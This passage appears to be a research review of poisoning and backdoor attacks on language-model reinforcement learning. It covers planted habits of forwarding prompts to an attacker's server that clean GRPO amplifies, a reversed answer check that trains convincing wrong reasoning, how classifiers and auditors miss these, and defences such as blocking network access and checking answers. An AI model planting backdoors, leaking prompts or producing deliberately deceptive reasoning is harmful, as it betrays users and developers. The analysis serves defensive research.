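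Sampling several responses makes at least one false alarm more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of eight harmless responses 34% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives this as one reason attacks that rely on many samples look stronger than they are.

These false alarms would raise the rates of both clean and poisoned models, so they can't easily explain the whole gap. They could explain part of it if the poisoned model writes in a style that leads the judges to make more errors, and these judges are less reliable on unusual text. But when the trigger is present, all three judges still rate the poisoned model far above the original, so the effect is likely real, though its exact size is uncertain. Having people label a few hundred responses from each model would resolve much of this uncertainty.

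### Screening the questions

Guo and colleagues concede that their long trigger is easier to detect than the short ones used in SFT attacks, even in a disguised style. Each poisoned question also contains an openly harmful request, which is out of place in a collection of mathematics problems. A developer could run a safety classifier on all 8,200 questions once, or look through the longest ones. Guo and colleagues did not test either check. The four defences they tried all protect a model that has already learned the backdoor.

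Screening has failed against other kinds of poison, but mostly where the poison looked harmless:

- In *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026), a safety model removed only 0.4% to 0.6% of poisoned conversations, and two sets of word-based rules removed none.
- *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes hiding 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples. Most of the detectors tested, which looked for unusual text, found none of them.
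- *Phantom Transfer* (2026) likewise presents poisoning that can survive defences applied to the data.

Poisoned questions that punish refusal are harder to hide, because the model must recognise a request as harmful before there is any refusal to punish. Before training, the developer could run the starting model on every question and set aside those it often refuses. This check takes little compute, but nobody seems to have tried it. A safety-trained model has little reason to refuse a real mathematics problem, but science and programming would produce more false alarms, since models sometimes refuse legitimate questions about chemistry or computer security. The attacker could respond by looking for requests that the model refuses only some of the time, but the check would at least limit which requests they could use.

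Screening is harder when a model trains on questions that arrive during use. Khattar and colleagues studied such models and found that simple filtering did not solve the problem.

A developer could also change the reward so that a separate judge model must approve each completion, as in the defence that Blagoev and colleagues tested. A harmful completion with the right answer would then score zero, the same as a refusal, and a group containing only those two kinds of completion would have no effect on the model. Only completions that solved the problem and declined the harmful request would earn a reward, so the poisoned questions would teach the model to do both. The judge would have to recognise harmful text in the middle of correct mathematics, and to do so more reliably than the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

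## Planted behaviour that clean training amplifies

Even a developer with clean questions, a sound verifier and trusted machines has to start from an existing model, whose training data someone may have poisoned. Most backdoor researchers study whether a planted behaviour survives later training. Lai and colleagues showed that later training can also make it much stronger. They trained two models to send questions to an outside server, but so weakly that the models did it at most twice in a thousand attempts. GRPO on clean questions then raised the rate to nearly 100% on the training questions, because the server returned correct answers.

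### Habits that take over

Researchers already knew that reinforcement learning can make a model use a minority style almost exclusively. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on mathematics datasets whose solutions had recognisably different styles, some written as programs and others in prose. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. Usually within one pass through the questions, each model was writing almost all its solutions in a single style. One model began with 28% of its solutions in one style and 62% in another, but still converged on the first. For models of that size, solutions in that style were usually correct more often.

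Models did not always converge on the most accurate style. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the rival dataset in pretraining, the model started with similar proportions but converged on the less accurate style, and ended up worse at mathematics. The result also varied with model size, as a model with a billion parameters converged on prose where one with 150 million had converged on programs. The covariance condition therefore usually predicts the result, but not always, and an attacker can't be sure which habits a given model will keep. All these styles were also common from the start, whereas the habit that Lai and colleagues planted was almost absent.

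### A server that returns right answers

Lai and colleagues worked with Qwen3-8B, an open model, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They planted the habit during SFT, using examples in which the model forwards the question to the server and builds its answer from the reply. The rest of the SFT data consisted of exam questions, school mathematics and database queries. For reinforcement learning, they drew 2,000 questions from each of at least five public datasets and did not alter the questions, the reward or the algorithm.

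During this stage, if the model's response to a question contained a command, the training environment ran it and showed the model the output before the model wrote its final answer. The prompts mentioned no tools, so nothing in them suggested contacting a server.

The server held a table of reference answers from the public datasets. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was available as a backup for questions missing from the table, but the table covered every question in the experiments, including the test questions. Lai and colleagues chose these conditions, which were close to ideal for an attacker, so that mistakes by the server would not obscure the effect of training.

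A correct answer passes the check whether the model worked it out or copied it from the server. On a question the model can't solve, only completions that copy the answer pass. Qwen's groups had four completions, so if one used the server and the other three failed, the one that used it got an advantage of 1.73 and the others got −0.58. Even perfect credit assignment would strengthen the habit of calling the server, because the call causes the right answer.

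### From two in a thousand to nearly all

For Qwen3-8B, the share of training completions that contacted the server stayed at 0% for 144 steps, then rose to nearly 100% by step 300. For Haiku, it began rising as early as step 40 and ended at about 98%. The behaviour carried over only partly to held-out questions from two other datasets, where Qwen contacted the server about 20% of the time and Haiku about 13%. Accuracy on those questions rose to about 30% for both models (Qwen started at about 10%), so the training would have seemed to a developer to be working.

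When Lai and colleagues repeated the Haiku experiment with three random seeds, the behaviour grew in every run but reached only 40% to 65% of training completions. The 98% is the high end of what they observed.

The covariance formula explains the long delay and the steep climb. While calls to the server are rare, the push on the habit is roughly proportional to how often it occurs. If calls always succeed and the model's own attempts succeed 44% of the time, the push is about ninety times as strong when 10% of completions call the server as when 0.1% do. The habit therefore spreads faster as it becomes more common, until most completions make the call.

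The attacker also benefits because training samples far more completions than a test does. With the settings Lai and colleagues list for Qwen, each training step produces 64 completions, so a behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of completions would appear about once every 16 steps. The same behaviour would have a 61% chance of never appearing in a test of 500 questions, the most they used.

They report that the rate of calls to the server was zero until step 144. They also report that these calls already had a higher advantage than other completions at about step 80, and they treat this timing as causal evidence for the mechanism. These measurements conflict, because a call can have an advantage only if it occurs, so the rate can't have been exactly zero until step 144. The early calls were probably too rare to show up in the reported rate.

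A separate Qwen run gives better evidence. Accuracy on the training questions rose from 44% to 97% while the share of completions that called the server rose from 2% to 97%. If every call had succeeded and the model's own ability had never changed, accuracy would have been about 74% at step 80, when 53% of completions called the server, and about 90% at step 96, when 81% did. The measured values were 79.7% and 90.6%. Each seems to come from the 64 completions of a single step, so a gap of a few points means little. The server can explain nearly all of the improvement, and most of it would presumably disappear if the server shut down.

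### Calling only on a trigger

A model that contacts an unfamiliar server for nearly every training question is easy to catch. But each call forwards the whole prompt, so the attacker may have collected thousands of the developer's questions by then. If the model were released with this behaviour, the attacker would also receive users' questions.

In a stealthier version, the poisoned examples contacted the server only when the question contained a trigger, an ordinary instruction that accompanies many multiple-choice questions. The reward can strengthen this behaviour only if the trigger also appears in the reinforcement learning questions. On held-out questions with the trigger, Qwen's rate of calls rose from about 1% to about 30% in 220 steps, and it made no calls without the trigger. Haiku's rate changed little for 50 steps, then reached about 73% by step 100.

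Haiku also called the server on about 7% of questions without the trigger. At that rate, 50 randomly chosen transcripts would have a 97% chance of including at least one call. The study's introduction mentions success of up to 95% on triggered questions, but this figure matches a preliminary comparison of triggers before reinforcement learning. The highest rate that clean training produced was Haiku's 73%.

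It is hard to establish how much poison the attack needs because the paper's figures are inconsistent. According to the main text, 600 steps of GRPO failed to amplify the habit in a second model with a "lower" poison rate of 2%, so the successful model must have had a rate above 2%. But according to two appendices, the poisoned examples made up less than 1% of the SFT data. According to one of these appendices, the version without a trigger requires about 3,000 poisoned examples. That could be under 1% only if the SFT data contained more than 300,000 examples, but a third of the data came from GSM8K, which has about 8,500 problems.

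The figure of under 1% is believable for the triggered version, which took effect on Haiku at 9 examples and on Qwen at 40 to 45, or 30 according to another passage. Lai and colleagues suggest that the triggered version needs fewer examples because there are only a few prompts on which it has to overcome the model's tendency to answer directly. Without a trigger, other runs succeeded with 500 examples on Qwen and 100 on Haiku. The failed run shows that a seed can be too weak for training to amplify, but not where the threshold lies.

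### Words copied from a reply

The attacker can also use the server to put text into completions that the laboratory's own model writes. GRPO trains the model only on tokens the model wrote, so the server's reply has no direct effect on the model's parameters. But the reply can include a passage alongside the right answer, with an instruction to repeat the passage. If the model does, the passage becomes part of its completion and receives the same advantage as the rest.

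Lai and colleagues tried this with a recommendation for Bambu Lab, a 3D printer maker. They tested Qwen on 103 held-out questions about which printer to buy. Mentions of Bambu Lab rose from 7% to 68% by step 380, while those of Creality, initially the most mentioned brand, fell from 64% to 21%.

They then replaced the recommendation with programming advice containing a security flaw that can let an outsider run commands on the machine. This experiment was better controlled because they counted only test responses in which the model did not contact the server, and trained another model without poison.

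| Model | Poisoned SFT examples | Insecure code before RL | Insecure code after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80 | 4% | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 6% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B | 300 | 6% | 72% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 30 | 10% | 18% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 40 | 8% | 18% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 50 | 12% | 22% |

The unpoisoned model never contacted the server, never received the bad advice and wrote no more insecure code than before. Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't explain the rise. The effect was much weaker on Nemotron, a 30-billion-parameter model. Lai and colleagues describe a test of 300 programming prompts, but every published rate is an even number, as it would be if each came from 50 responses. If so, each Nemotron increase amounts to four or five responses, though the rate rose in all three runs.

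The pressure to copy the passage should fade once every completion contains it, as with the album title in shared training. By then the model may produce the text without the server. In the programming test it wrote the flawed code unprompted, so cutting off the server after training would not remove the problem.

Haiku resisted the brand promotion. It identified the passage as an attempt to make it advertise and gave answers such as "I won't copy that message about Bambu Lab". Its safety training did not stop it from sending questions to the server, perhaps because those calls did not require it to repeat anything objectionable. Lai and colleagues caution that the same training might not stop a subtler bias. They report the insecure-code experiment only for Qwen and Nemotron, so it is unknown whether Haiku would also have refused to write insecure code.

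### When clean training removes a backdoor

Clean training can also have the opposite effect, as it did with the SFT backdoor that Sanderson and colleagues planted. Other studies found that it barely changed a backdoor.

| Study | Planted behaviour | Clean training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Asking a server for the answer | GRPO with checked answers | 0–0.2% | Nearly 100% of training completions |
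| Sanderson and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | Complying with harmful requests | Preference training | Over 90% | 0% |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 4B model | Running an attacker's script | GRPO on command-line tasks | 91.3% | 92.7% |

The differences between these results can be explained by whether the training rewards the planted behaviour, opposes it or never encounters it. Sanderson and colleagues used preference data about harmlessness, in which people had mostly favoured the safer response. This data taught the models to do the opposite of what the attacker had planted, on the same kind of request. In the server experiments, the planted behaviour produced right answers, which the verifier rewarded.

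The backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* went through preference training as well, on data from the same public collection, and its success rate only moved from 92.0% to 91.3%. A preference for harmless conversation has little bearing on which commands a model runs. (The study counts a success if any of 32 attempts produces the planted command.)

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, planted a backdoor that made a customer-service model leak users' data, then trained the model with GRPO on 200 clean tasks. The share of tasks it completed rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the backdoor's success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. They explain that a reward for completing the task gives no signal against a leak that doesn't interfere with the task. That is true, but the training tasks also lacked the trigger. If the leak never occurred during training,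 even a reward with a penalty for leaks would have given no signal against it. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, also found that planted tool calls survived clean GRPO almost unchanged.

Sanderson and colleagues describe their backdoor as deactivated, not eliminated, because later poisoning could bring it back. Corrupting 5% of the preference labels used to train a reward model had almost no effect on a clean model, but it revived the backdoor in the larger models that already had one. In the smallest model, even 10% did not revive it. Adding a round of clean preference training between the two poisoned stages suppressed the backdoor enough that the corrupted reward model could no longer revive it.

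Sanderson and colleagues credit GRPO with resistance to preference poisoning. But training without preference labels also lacks the clean preferences that suppressed the backdoor in their experiments, so a developer who trains only on checked answers can't count on the same protection.

An attacker who runs the reinforcement learning can reward the backdoor directly. *Sleeper Cell* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who does this and then publishes the model. The reward required a planted tool call after a certain date and gave nothing if the model mentioned the call. SFT had already taught the model nearly all of this behaviour. Success rose only from 98.1% after SFT to 99.6% after GRPO, and the share of responses that revealed the call fell from 0.23% to 0.16%. The experiments with the server are stronger evidence of what reinforcement learning can add, because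 the behaviour started near zero and nobody had tampered with the reward.

### What the attack depends on

The attacker has to poison an early stage of training strongly enough and run a server that the model can reach throughout reinforcement learning, which Lai and colleagues consider hard to achieve in practice. They also assume that the SFT data and the reinforcement learning questions partly overlap. Whether a model would apply the habit to quite different tasks depends on how varied its training is. Expanding the question pool from five datasets to seven made a triggered version generalize better to held-out questions.

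The server must also answer questions more accurately than the model. It can look up the answers to public questions, but its simple text matching fails if the developer rewords the questions. It would have to solve private questions itself, and outperforming the model on these becomes difficult when the model in training is among the best available. Lai and colleagues suggest that such a model might still learn to consult the server selectively and use whatever helps. Their experiments did not test this, since the table always contained the answer.

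Network access is the condition a developer can most easily change. *The Missing Half* (2026), a study of risks during training, notes that some sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models run code, allow network access by default. Developers sometimes loosen the restrictions further so that tools work. According to Lai and colleagues, an Alibaba model once opened an outside connection during training with no attacker involved.

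### Finding the calls

Lai and colleagues used two automatic methods to examine about 1% of the training completions from a Haiku run. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, flagged 13 of 409 completions as unsafe, but none of the 13 contained a call to the server. This is unsurprising, since the classifier is meant to detect harmful content and a forwarded mathematics question contains none.

They then had Claude Haiku audit the transcripts and refined its instructions several times. With the best version, Haiku flagged 22 completions, only one of which was a real call (4.5% precision). Lai and colleagues don't report how many calls it missed, which matters more to a defender. Its instructions included flagging requests to outside addresses that the task had not called for, so the result reflects poorly on this particular auditor.

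Safety classifiers did no better on the data that Boisvert and colleagues poisoned directly. The most sensitive of the four they tried caught 7.8% of the poisoned customer-service examples and wrongly flagged 51.8% of the clean ones. The tool calls looked normal out of context, and even clean customer-service records are full of addresses and card numbers.

But a developer does not need to infer these calls from transcripts, because the training environment executes every command and can record every address the model contacts. In the server experiments, thousands of requests would go to one unfamiliar address, so counting requests per address would reveal them. Detection is harder when the model legitimately browses the web, because the attacker's server is then one address among many. Lai and colleagues leave open whether a purpose-built detector would work, and recommend monitoring tool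 use during and after reinforcement learning.

### Closing the connection

Several recent training systems block outside connections by default, mainly to stop models from looking up published solutions. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes sandboxes with a separate list of permitted addresses for each task. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes rules that can permit one page of a site while blocking others, and a mode that only records what the rules would have blocked. A developer could use this mode to find unexpected calls before deciding on the rules.

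Whether the limit holds can depend on where the developer enforces it. Developers commonly route traffic through a proxy, an intermediary that filters requests, but *Arctic-SWE* (2026) warns that a model can see the proxy settings and switch them off. The *Arctic-SWE* sandboxes block traffic in the network itself and test the block each time they start. *Sandman* (2026), which describes another training system, shows why such tests are needed. It reports a check of six sandboxes labelled as cut off from the internet, all of which could reach it.

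In the experiments with the server, blocking the connection would probably have removed the attacker's advantage and also led training to weaken the model's habit of calling the server. If a call doesn't return in time, the environment treats the model's response as its final answer. A response that is mostly a failed command would normally be wrong, so each attempt to reach the server would lower the reward.

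Permitted addresses remain a gap because many systems allow downloads from public software registries, where anyone can publish. The library import in shared training relied on a model's access to that kind of code.

Another option is to give the verifier the information it lacks. In *Signed RL Environments* (2026), the system records each tool call and outside request in a signed log, and the verifier reads nothing else. A developer could then give zero reward to any completion that contacted an unapproved address, even if the final answer was right. Nobody has yet tried this on a model with the planted server habit.

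### Testing the finished model

Lai and colleagues advise testing the model again after reinforcement learning. A simple test would be to run the same questions with and without network access. In the Qwen run that reached 97% accuracy, the score should fall to roughly 44% when the model can't reach the server.

A trigger makes testing harder because the developer doesn't know what to put in the prompt. But clean training can amplify a triggered habit only if the trigger occurs in the training questions. Running the finished model on those questions should therefore activate the backdoor, and recording the model's tool calls should reveal it, even if the developer doesn't know the trigger phrase.

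This would not reveal a backdoor that clean training merely left intact, such as the planted script in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, whose trigger may never have appeared in the later data. That study recommends checking commands before they run, restricting what the model can access and asking a person to approve risky operations. Pallakonda and colleagues add that a second model could compare each command with the user's request. These checks on commands would not catch the printer recommendation or the insecure code, which the model produces without calling any tool. To catch those, the developer would have to test the model's answers and compare them with its answers from before reinforcement learning.

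## A reversed answer check that rewards convincing errors

An attacker who can rewrite the verifier doesn't have to get anything past it, unlike one who uses completions, questions or an outside server. In *DecepChain*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models with an answer check that rewards wrong answers when a particular phrase appears in the question and works normally otherwise. The phrase is a common four-word question that users might well type themselves. After this training, the phrase made the models fail nearly every school mathematics problem, though their working looked much as it usually did.

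### The reward and its first failure

Let $c$ be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let $v$ be 1 if the completion passes a set of format rules and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} c & \text{without the trigger} \\ 0.8\,(1-c) + 0.2\,v & \text{with the trigger} \end{cases}$$

When a question contained the trigger, a wrong answer earned 1 point if it was formatted correctly and 0.8 if it wasn't. A right answer earned 0.2 points if it was formatted correctly and none if it wasn't. Half of the training questions contained the trigger.

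Shen and colleagues added the format term because the model hacked the attacker's reward when the reward used only the reversed answer check. Some completions gave the right answer and then a wrong one. The check read only the last answer, so these completions earned the full reward, even though a reader would also have seen the right answer. Other outputs collapsed into repeated sentences or fragments of the instructions.

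The main new rule allows only one marked answer, so a completion with two loses the format points. If a model reasons separately before responding, the rule allows one answer in each part. The answer can't be empty or appear in the first sentence, no sentence may occur more than five times, and the working may not repeat the instructions.

The format term adds only 0.2 to the reward, but GRPO rescales rewards within each group. Suppose four completions of a triggered question are all wrong and one of them gives two answers. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.8, so the advantages are 0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the last, the same as if the last reward were 0. This may be why results were stable with format weights from 0.1 to 0.4, while a weight of zero led to collapse.

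None of these rules concerns the mathematics. In honest training, format rules keep solutions readable and help the verifier find the answer. Here they remove the repetition, stray text and second answers that would make a reader suspicious, but leave the error in place. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) provides independent evidence that such surface features matter. Adding true but irrelevant statements to the start of a model's reasoning cut the share of answers that GPT-4o accepted from 48.6% to 18.4%, although the answers were the same.

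### Errors in the model's own style

To get convincing errors, Shen and colleagues collected wrong solutions that the model itself had written and that passed the format rules, then added the trigger to the corresponding questions. They did this before reinforcement learning. For SFT of the smallest Qwen model, they used 105 of these examples and 105 correct solutions to questions without the trigger.

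SFT alone had no visible effect. The SFT-only model solved 84.2% of GSM8K problems without the trigger and 84.9% with it. After reinforcement learning with the reversed check, the model solved 0.8% with the trigger.

But when Shen and colleagues skipped SFT, the triggered outputs became gibberish, and a judge model rated none of the reasoning on GSM8K as plausible. The reward may explain why. Without SFT, the model may seldom make a fluent mistake on an easy question, and gibberish with a wrong answer earns 0.8 while a well-written right answer earns 0.2. Once every completion is gibberish, they all earn 0.8, so the reward doesn't push the model back towards fluent text.

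In one published example, the model must work out how fast a man runs if he covers 60 miles in six hours spread over three days. It writes a correct program but reports the output as 5.5 miles per hour, when the program would print 10. In another, the model adds up several people's paintball guns but leaves out the five that belong to one person, then gives the total when the answer should be an equal share. Anyone who ran the program would catch the first error, but catching the second requires rereading the question.

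### Accuracy with and without the trigger

Shen and colleagues trained on GSM8K, then on harder competition problems, and tested on six mathematics benchmarks. The table shows percentage accuracy on two of them.

| Model | GSM8K, honest training | GSM8K, reversed check, no trigger | GSM8K, reversed check, trigger | MATH500, honest training | MATH500, reversed check, no trigger | MATH500, reversed check, trigger |
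|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 85.9 | 83.2 | 0.8 | 73.0 | 72.4 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 90.8 | 89.3 | 0.0 | 74.2 | 77.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.2 | 68.2 | 0.1 | 42.3 | 38.6 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 85.9 | 77.9 | 1.5 | 80.8 | 78.8 | 6.8 |

Attack success here is the percentage of triggered questions that the model answers wrongly. Shen and colleagues point out that this measure is misleading on very hard tests. The 1.5B Qwen model trained without poisoning already fails 87% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, a math competition.

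The smallest Qwen model lost about 2.5 points of clean accuracy on average across the six benchmarks, but the distilled reasoning model lost 8 points on GSM8K, a drop that a developer who knew what score to expect might notice. The attack also worked on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose GSM8K accuracy was 93.6% without the trigger and 1.6% with it.

Shen and colleagues also report that the behaviour carried over to GPQA, a set of expert science questions. This evidence is weak because the models scored only 15% to 23% without the trigger, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

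### Who trusts the wrong reasoning

Fifteen people with degrees in engineering, mathematics or related subjects each marked 150 solutions as trusted or not, with 30 seconds for each. Averaged over the six benchmarks, they trusted 86% of solutions from honestly trained models and 72% of deceptive solutions. They trusted 48% of solutions from BadChain, an older attack that inserts a visibly odd step.

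Trust in the deceptive solutions differed from trust in ordinary ones by 13 points, which suggests that readers noticed something, although Shen and colleagues call the two levels of trust indistinguishable. When five other people had three minutes per solution, the gap shrank to two points (88% and 86%). Some of those rates appear to be based on fewer than 30 answers, so they are weak evidence that extra time doesn't help.

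Raters had instructions to judge whether the working looked plausible and ignore whether the answer was right, so the ratings mostly measure style. On AIME, people trusted 77% of the honest models' solutions, though those models solve only about 13% of the problems.

The judge models had similar instructions. Depending on the benchmark, GPT-4o-mini rated 84% to 99.9% of the smallest model's deceptive solutions as plausible, and GPT-5 rated 81% to 99.6% as plausible. The instructions included a sentence allowing small errors. Removing it changed the scores only modestly, but the judges were still rating plausibility.

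Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people the more useful question of whether an answer was correct, and paid them for judging well. The participants were school leavers who mostly couldn't solve the problems, with 25 in each group. Half of the answers were wrong, though no attacker was involved. Seeing DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as well as the answer raised acceptance of right answers from 60% to 75%, but acceptance of wrong answers barely changed, from 54.2% to 54.0%. Showing people arguments for and against the answer reduced acceptance of wrong answers only to 46.9%.

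People can miss errors even when they are looking for them. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants who overlooked a flaw trusted the reasoning almost as much as they trusted flawless reasoning. Omissions, like the missing paintball guns, were the hardest flaws to detect.

Model judges vary more. Tu and colleagues had several models judge factual answers, only 23% of which were right. Seeing the reasoning as well as the answers raised Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate from 58% to 88% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 43% to 19%. A stronger judge can therefore use reasoning to find mistakes, but every judge accepted more answers when a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had written the reasoning. *C2-Faith* (2026) describes a likely cause. When the judge it examined wrongly accepted an altered step, the judge's explanation tended to say that the step followed without checking it.

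### Further training

The backdoor in the smallest Qwen model survived further GRPO training on clean competition problems. The share of triggered questions the model got wrong fell from 99.2% to 98.7% on GSM8K and from 89.5% to 85.5% on MATH500. This is unsurprising because the clean questions lacked the trigger, as in the customer-service experiment by Boisvert and colleagues.

More surprisingly, SFT on 500 triggered questions with right answers also had no effect. But SFT on 210 examples had failed to plant the behaviour, so SFT at this scale may be too weak to plant or remove it.

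Shen and colleagues don't report results for the most direct remedy, which is to run GRPO on triggered questions with an honest answer check. If 0.8% of completions are right, about one in eight groups of 16 would contain a right answer that training could reinforce. The developer would have to know the trigger, or the training questions would have to contain it by chance.

### Sound reasoning, wrong answer

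Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MirageBackdoor*, aimed for the opposite combination, sound reasoning with only the final answer wrong. Their poisoned SFT examples, 5% of the data, pair a correct solution with an answer the attacker chose. In training, the model also writes an extra passage after the answer, where it records whether the trigger was present and predicts its own scores. In use, generation stops before this passage, so users never see it.

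The GRPO reward then adds four parts, each worth up to 1 point:

| Part | What earns the point |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The right answer without the trigger, or the attacker's answer with it |
| Trigger | The trigger is in the question |
| Format | No required section is empty |
| Consistency | The model's predicted scores match the actual ones, with partial credit |

In the published algorithm, the trigger part of the reward is the same for every completion of a question, so it does not affect the advantages. The model can learn to recognise the trigger only through the accuracy and consistency parts. No part of the reward scores the reasoning, so the reasoning stays sound only as far as the model keeps imitating the correct solutions from SFT.

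Zeng and colleagues tested five Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four datasets of mathematics and common-sense questions. On average, the models gave the attacker's answer to between 84% and 96% of triggered questions. Their accuracy on questions without the trigger was close to or above that of unpoisoned models. Without the extra passage, the averages for triggered questions ranged from 45% to 72%. Further SFT and reinforcement learning on clean data lowered the smallest model's rate only from 95.8% to 92.1%.

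*DecepChain* did much worse in the same comparison, with averages between 19% and 67%, but the test put it at a disadvantage. Shen and colleagues had put the trigger in half of their questions and aimed for any wrong answer, whereas Zeng and colleagues poisoned 5% of the data and required a specific wrong answer.

*MirageBackdoor* also used GPT-5 to reject any solution with a mistake in its reasoning. GPT-5 accepted 91% of the reasoning from *MirageBackdoor* but only 60% from the paper's version of *DecepChain*, so a judge told to look for errors finds many that one judging plausibility misses. Even so, the reasoning in *MirageBackdoor* isn't always sound. In the paper's example, about the profit on a renovated house, the reasoning applies a percentage to the repair bill rather than the original price and gets $75,000 instead of the correct $70,000. The paper criticises *DecepChain* for the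 same misreading.

The final answer in that example is $140,000, so comparing it with the reasoning should expose the attack. Yet when Zeng and colleagues had GPT-5 check whether the two agreed on GSM8K, it flagged only 5.7% of the attack's outputs and wrongly flagged 5.3% of clean ones. These results are hard to reconcile with the example, or with their statement that the check works well on structured mathematics. They call such checks too costly for routine use, but the GPT-5 check cost about $4 for 1,300 questions and added 31% to the response time. A short program that compares the last figure in the reasoning with the answer might do better.

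Checking whether the reasoning matches the answer is less useful against *DecepChain*, because the error usually appears in both. When Shen and colleagues had the model check its own output for contradictions, it flagged 31% of triggered GSM8K outputs and 24% of clean ones.

### Protecting the verifier and testing the answers

Both studies assume an attacker who controls training. Shen and colleagues concede that they need full control of everything after pretraining and present their work as a worst-case stress test. Zeng and colleagues assume the attacker poisons a model and publishes it for others to download. Neither study shows that an outsider could poison a developer's own model this way.

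An attacker who could change only the verifier would have a harder task. The training questions would already have to contain the trigger, and the experiment without SFT suggests that the model would respond to it with gibberish instead of convincing errors. Anyone who read the triggered outputs would notice the gibberish.

The reversal also works only if the verifier can detect whether the question contains the trigger. If developers give the verifier only the model's final answer and the reference answer, it can't detect the trigger, though an attacker could still falsify the reference answers. Rescoring some completions with a separately written verifier and an independent copy of the reference answers would expose both kinds of tampering, as well as many accidental verifier errors. If 5% of completions have the wrong reward, a random sample of 100 has a 99.4% chance of including at least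 one. Developers can also compare the verifier's code with a reviewed version before each run. Neither study tests these measures.

People who download a finished model have no verifier or training record to inspect. *Critical-CoT* (Truong and Le, 2026) fine-tunes the model to point out and ignore suspicious phrases, and its training examples include the phrase that Shen and colleagues used. *TraceGuard* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and uses a separate 4-billion-parameter model to check each step, including whether the conclusion follows. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, was 93.5% across three families of attack.

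Checking the answer itself works against both designs, because both produce a wrong answer however good the reasoning looks. A user can run the program the model wrote, substitute the result back into the problem or ask an unrelated model to solve the same problem. Before adopting a model, a developer could repeat an ordinary benchmark with various everyday phrases added to the questions. The developer wouldn't need the exact trigger, since similar wordings also activated both backdoors. A fall in accuracy from 83% to below 1% would be obvious within ten questions.

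## Unchecked behaviour when nobody is attacking

Training on clean questions with an honest verifier can also change behaviour that the reward ignores, by amounts ranging from almost nothing to a great deal. In the Llama runs by Guo and colleagues, clean mathematics training caused most of the fall in the safety score. The fair measure of an attack is therefore the difference between poisoned training and the same training without the poison.

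### Safety after training on checked answers

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, an Amazon study by Cho, Song and colleagues, offers the most favourable evidence. It compared six Qwen2.5 models trained with RLVR against the models they started from, using 1,418 harmful or provocative prompts from five collections. Two automatic judges rated the responses, one scoring harmfulness from 0 to 4 and the other giving a yes-or-no verdict. On average, RLVR lowered the share of harmful responses by 3.2 percentage points and left the harmfulness score almost unchanged. In two models trained by SFT on worked solutions, the share of harmful responses rose by 24.8 points.

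The averages hide a split between the models. Combining the five collections according to their size gives these rates of harmful responses:

| Starting model | Training | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | RLVR, mathematics | 26.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | RLVR with GRPO, mathematics | 59.8 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | RLVR with REINFORCE++, mathematics | 59.8 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.5 | 15.2 |
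| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.5 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.8 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8 | 44.1 |

The average improvement comes entirely from the two versions of Qwen2.5-Math, which answered most of the requests harmfully to begin with. The other four RLVR models became slightly more harmful. The largest rise was in the 32B model, mostly on the BeaverTails collection, where its rate of harmful answers went from 9.9% to 15.7%. That difference is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

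The comparison with SFT is also uneven, because RLVR barely improved the 32B model's mathematics. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 13.3% to 16.7%, while the two SFT models reached 60.0% and 53.3%. A model that has learned little has had little opportunity to lose its safety training. The study supports the claim that RLVR does much less damage than SFT on long worked solutions, but it does not show that RLVR is harmless.

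Cho and colleagues also offer a theory. They treat each completion as following one of many possible paths, with a fixed chance of success and a fixed chance of being safe on each path. At the optimum, RLVR multiplies the probability of a path by a factor that grows with its chance of success. The resulting change in safety is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

where $s$ is a path's safety and $w$ is that factor. If safety and success are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. This is the covariance condition for habits again, with safe behaviour as the habit.

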